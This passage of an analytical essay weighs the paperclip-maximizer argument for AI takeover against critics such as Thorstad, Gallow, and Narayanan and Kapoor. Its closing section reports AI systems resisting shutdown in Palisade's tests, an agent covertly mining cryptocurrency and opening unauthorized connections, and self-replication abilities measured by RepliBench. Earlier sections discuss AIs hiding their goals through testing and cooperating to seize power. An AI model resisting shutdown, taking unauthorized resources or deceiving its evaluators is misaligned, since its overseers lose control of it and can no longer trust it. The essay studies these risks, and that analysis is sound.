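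Resemblance could matter because stories affect which possibilities people notice. Chiang says that a superintelligence could, with equal justification, take almost any form, such as a kindly genie or a mathematician that only proves theorems. If technologists imagine only ruthless competitors, they may overestimate the probability of getting one. This is a good reason to list the alternatives, but the alternatives may not be safe. Some commenters on Slate Star Codex replied that a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would also seek more resources for proving them, which is essentially Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis.

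The bias can also make people worry too little. A film needs a fight that people might win, so films rarely show anything like Sotala's gradual takeover. Someone who learned about AI from films might watch for armed robots and overlook a gradual takeover, which could also lead to conclusion A, the loss of the resources people live on.

A known failure rate for predictions about AI would be stronger evidence against the argument than its resemblance to science fiction. Armstrong and Sotala looked for one in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which compares 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. These results are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but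 they bear less on the paperclip argument, which doesn't say when anyone will build a superintelligence.

A failure rate for ideas from science fiction is harder to find because it depends on which ideas we count. Novels described moon flights and atomic bombs before either existed, but they also described time machines, which nobody has built. People also remember successes such as Verne's more easily than the many fictional inventions that were never built, so a list of famous examples would make fiction look more reliable than it is.

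All predictions of human extinction have failed so far, but a correct one would have left nobody to record it. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence against new predictions of extinction than it looks. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, since people would survive to check them.

Predictions from the same group of people may also share the same mistakes. Cegłowski complains that anyone who accepts the danger of AI must also accept nanotechnology, immortality and expansion across the galaxy. MIRI answers that these are separate beliefs, and that someone can worry about AI while thinking molecular nanotechnology is unfeasible. The beliefs are logically separate, but they have often spread through the same circles. Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Becker's book by a critic of Drexler's vision of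 nanotechnology, describes a 2005 weekend in San Francisco where the reviewer met Drexler, Merkle and other leading transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. If such a group turned out to be badly wrong about nanotechnology, we should trust its judgement about AI somewhat less, especially where we can't check its reasoning.

Cegłowski's talk opens with a case in which people could check. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse:

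¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + α + 17.7 MeV.

The physicists at Los Alamos didn't dismiss the idea that an experiment could end the world just because it sounded like science fiction. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for calculating whether a superintelligence could overcome human resistance, so the track record of similar predictions deserves more weight here than it did at Los Alamos.

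## What remains of the argument without exotic technology?

Without exotic technology, a machine could not take the Earth apart or reach other galaxies, but people could still lose control of the resources they need to live. The risk depends on how many capable machines there are, what goals they have and how much of the economy people hand over to them.

### Taking the assumptions away

To test which assumptions were necessary, we changed one detail of the story at a time and kept the rest. Here we remove the details in order, without restoring any. As before, A is the loss of the resources people live on, B is the conversion of the Earth, and C is the conversion of much of the reachable universe.

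| What we remove | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light travel | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Interstellar probes | Follows | Follows | Fails |
| Planet-scale engineering | Follows | Fails | Fails |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Follows, with less support | Fails | Fails |
| Any ability beyond that of a skilled human | Needs a different argument | Fails | Fails |

Removing faster-than-light travel doesn't change the argument, since Bostrom's estimates never assumed it. Without interstellar probes, the machine has to stay in the solar system, but it can still collect enough of the Sun's energy to dismantle the Earth, as long as planet-scale engineering is possible.

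Removing nanotechnology affects A differently. A superintelligence would not need nanomachines to take over a farm or a power station, but they were one way it might defeat the owners. Without them, it would have to use existing weapons, computer networks, engineered microbes or factories that people had already automated. A still follows if a superintelligence could overcome human resistance by these means, but anyone whose main reason for believing this was nanomachines now has less reason to believe it.

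The original story fails at its last step, because a single machine with the abilities of a skilled engineer couldn't defeat eight billion people any more than a single engineer could. A defender of A then has to find another source for the machine's advantage.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, finds it in numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a great many copies. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training would then pay for

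10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

The size of the first batch depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If a copy needed 100 times as much, there would be about 3 million of them, no more than the workforce of a few large companies. They would have to increase greatly in number before they could rival humanity.

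Karnofsky argues that people couldn't rely on switching off the servers, because the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, such as property that human allies had rented for them. He compares this to a revolution, in which people wait to attack the government until they see a chance to win together. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies or countries would protect people, because the AIs on every side might cooperate against them.

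That cooperation is his weakest premise. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason to later essays. Copies of a paperclip maximizer would cooperate easily, but copies that each wanted the highest score for their own work would be rivals, and some might gain by reporting the others. His argument therefore supports the claim that a large population of AIs could take control, but doesn't show that they would try.

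### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks why AIs would try to gain power. The systems he discusses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. They don't have to be better than people at everything, so they fall between a skilled human and a superintelligence.

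His argument has six premises, and in 2021 he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
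| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until almost everyone permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other numbers would also get about 10 per cent.

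Carlsmith argues that many systems could each gain money, computers and influence until people could no longer take these back. He doesn't assume a sudden jump in ability, an intelligence explosion or a single machine that rules the world. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no single human rules them.

The fifth premise is close to conclusion A, and it has the least support. Carlsmith warns that seeking power is very different from getting it. People would have their own AI to help defend them, and they might learn from early failures, just as countries such as the United States built fewer nuclear power stations after several accidents. But global warming is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about the warming in the 1980s.

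Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's godlike machine with one that has fairly ordinary abilities, such as hacking and making money, but doesn't show in enough detail how these would lead to a catastrophe. He adds that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fail. This is a good reason to doubt extinction but a weaker reason to doubt A, because people can lose control of land and energy while most of them are still alive.

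### Do most goals lead to power?

Carlsmith's fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, which is also premise 2 of the paperclip argument. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the idea in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would lean towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources.

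A small calculation shows why a tendency towards having more choices might not be alarming. Suppose that an agent gives every possible outcome a random score. One action, seizing power, leaves *k* outcomes open, and each of *n* other actions leads to a single outcome. The agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the *k* + *n* outcomes, so it seizes power with probability

*k*/(*k* + *n*).

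If *k* is 10, seizing power is ten times as likely as any other single action. Its probability is 91 per cent if there is only one other action. If there are 999 others, its probability is about 1 per cent, so the agent will almost certainly do something else.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes from Gallow's work that showing that AIs would seek power in a troubling way requires more substantial assumptions about what the AIs are like. It suggests that much may depend on technical facts about how engineers build them.

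*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to Bostrom. It also chooses an agent's goals at random to represent our ignorance of them, and it finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't tell which of two actions gives an agent more power until we know its goal, so the claim may not help us much in predicting what the agent will do. It helps more if the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Suppose that, in the calculation above, seizing power left open every outcome the other actions lead to. No goal would then give the agent a reason not to seize it, unless the attempt might fail or would itself set back that goal.

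Removing exotic technology therefore weakens premise 2 as well as premise 3, because a machine that would probably lose has less reason to try. How much less depends on its goal. Suppose it now scores *s* a year, would score *S* a year if it took over, and would score nothing if it tried and failed. It should try if its chance of success is greater than *s*/*S*. If taking over would make it only ten times better off, the threshold is 10 per cent. A paperclip maximizer that uses 1,000 tonnes of steel a year could gain the world's entire output of about 1.9 billion tonnes, so it should try even if its chance of success is about one in two million, unless it expects a better chance later.

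Gallow's result counts against the step from "we don't know what the machine's goal will be" to "it will probably want our resources", but it is no reassurance if somebody has already built a paperclip maximizer. To restore that step, defenders of the argument need evidence that the usual ways of training AI tend to produce open-ended goals.

### How fast could a machine improve itself?

A machine that started with ordinary abilities might soon exceed them. Bostrom argued that it could redesign itself, use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again, and far surpass people within months or even days. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

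Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but doubts that growth of this kind would continue for long, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew eighteenfold. He thinks machines would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out for any researcher.

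He also argues that more computing adds surprisingly little intelligence. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a candidate: the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Companies spent far more on training over those years, so the trend doesn't show that machines could keep it going by redesigning themselves.

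An older reply to Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a simple equation. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's idea that intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If both effort and difficulty increase with intelligence, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*)/(*cI* + *d*),

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. If *c* were zero, the difficulty would stay the same and intelligence would grow exponentially. With any positive *c*, the growth rate settles down to *a*/*c*, so intelligence increases by the same amount each year and never explodes.

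Benthall then asks how a machine could get better at prediction, which it would need for hacking, persuasion and most other tasks. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions without learning more about the world, which requires more data. New software alone therefore won't improve its predictions very much, and it has to acquire hardware and data from outside.

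Benthall says that his result doesn't settle the matter, and his analysis leaves a large gap because a machine with money and an internet connection could buy both hardware and data. Steady growth could also be dangerous if *a*/*c* were large. His result is a reason to watch what a machine can buy and connect to, which is close to his recommendation that people worry about access to data.

Luuk used simulations to estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. His agents look for useful hypotheses among useless ones. An agent of intelligence *β*, between 0 and 1, picks a useful hypothesis with probability

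*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*,

where *r* is the fraction of hypotheses that are useful. However rare the useful ones are, an agent with *β* = 0.9 can't find them more than nine times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. Slow experiments limit both of them. When each test took 100 units of time instead of one, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units to finish instead of 9.4.

In another simulation, tests were fast but some steps needed outside permission. The cleverer agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times because both agents spent much of their time waiting. These limits are partly built into the model, in which intelligence can't shorten a test or get around the need for permission. A real machine might find quicker tests or bypass an approval by hacking.

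If the sceptics are right about growth, a lone machine is unlikely to outgrow everyone in a few days, and people get more time to notice problems and respond. But Karnofsky's argument requires only more copies, not cleverer ones, and the main limit on their number is the supply of chips and electricity.

### Who gives the machine its power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate pays too much attention to intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give a system, and they can give a very capable one very little. In the earlier chess comparison, people would choose how many pieces the machine starts with.

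They apply this to the paperclip case, arguing that nobody puts an untested machine in charge of a steel industry. A machine first has to prove itself in less important jobs, and one that takes its instructions too literally will fail there. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important work.

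This objection is strong against a machine that misunderstands what people want, but weaker against one that understands and has a different goal. Carlsmith agrees that companies won't knowingly use a system that is plainly misbehaving, because it wouldn't be useful. He worries about a system that behaves well in every test, perhaps because it knows that good behaviour will get it out of the laboratory. He imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections, and they work for food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew they might one day seize power, somebody would hire them during the next pandemic, and anyone who refused to use them would fall behind.

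Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might hide its goals, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on. They also expect AI adoption to stay slow where mistakes are dangerous. Critics answer that this describes the most careful users. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler after an update, and users kept asking it questions after the company fixed it. A chatbot that insults people is much less dangerous than a machine that runs a power grid, but the episode shows that a public failure doesn't always drive users away.

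The disagreement depends on whether the least careful organizations will control anything important. One reckless company could do only limited damage if everyone else kept their machines under control. If competition forced the careful ones to copy it, the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would become weaker just as the machines gained more power.

### Losing control without a takeover

Competition might disempower people even if no machine wants power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If machines did nearly all the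 work more cheaply, companies that kept people on would lose to those that didn't, and wages would stop being most people's source of income.

In the milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. It may seem odd that people could go hungry in a booming economy, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that people and machines spend the same fraction of their incomes on land. People then get

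*Y*ₕ/(*Y*ₕ + *Y*ₘ)

of it, where *Y*ₕ is their income and *Y*ₘ is the income that machines control. If people's income doubles while machines come to control 198 times what people earned at the start, people's share of the land falls from all of it to 1 per cent. They could buy far more films and software than before, and far less food.

This is conclusion A, and it doesn't require superintelligence, a secret plan or a single goal. It goes further than Bostrom's case of competing digital minds by explaining why people might not stop the process. They could vote for higher taxes on machines, but companies could use their growing profits to lobby against those taxes. A government funded by such taxes would depend less on its citizens' work and might care less about their votes. AI could also shape what people read and believe, which would make it harder to organize.

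The weakest premise is that all these defences would fail together. People start with the votes, property and armies, and they could keep an income from shares in the machines or payments from the state. Oil-rich countries suggest that such defences could either fail or hold. Many governments funded by oil are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, saves the revenue for its people.

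*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes another premise, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while society changes around it. For instance, mass unemployment might cause a recession or political revolt that cut off investment in AI before machines had replaced most workers. Such a crisis could stop progress or only delay it, depending on what people did during the interruption.

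Even if every step of its argument is right, *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't support the paperclip argument, because it reaches conclusion A from different premises. Defenders who switch to it give up the claim that one machine with an arbitrary goal would take everything.

### Do current systems seek resources?

Researchers now have some evidence about whether AI systems acquire resources without being told to. In an early example that Carlsmith describes, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding the hiders, but both teams learned to take control of nearby blocks and ramps. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public case of an AI system seeking power against its designers' intentions.

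Later studies come closer. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether AI agents can do things they would need to do to survive and spread on their own, such as obtaining money and computers. The best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It passed that mark in nine groups at the hardest level. It could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks. The agents were following instructions, so the results don't show whether they would do any of this unasked.

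*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested language models for such inclinations by giving them written scenarios with a goal. In some cases, a model whose goal was to make money tried to copy itself. Answers to written scenarios are weak evidence of what a model would do with real money and real computers.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether models would let people switch them off. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they specified that the shutdown took priority, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.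 Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that some still interfered, up to 97 per cent of the time in one setting. The results depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, and finishing a set of maths problems is a much smaller aim than staying in existence.

The most direct example of an agent taking resources was an accident. Researchers working with Alibaba reported around the end of 2025 that an agent called ROME, while training on other tasks, had used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and the researchers found out after security alerts. Because this was an incident rather than a controlled experiment, we can't tell how often an agent would do this. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying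 to find out how their test was scored.

These cases give premise 2 some support, since systems with different tasks tried to gain computing resources or keep running. But they fall far short of conclusion A. An AI that seized a thousand servers, at the 10 kilowatts each that Roberts gives, would use less than a millionth of the energy that people used in 1998. To bring about A, it would also have to keep pursuing a goal after its task had ended and keep what it had taken when people tried to recover it. Some cases may have gone undetected, but in those described here, the systems took computing time and network access, and nobody lost food, water or electricity.
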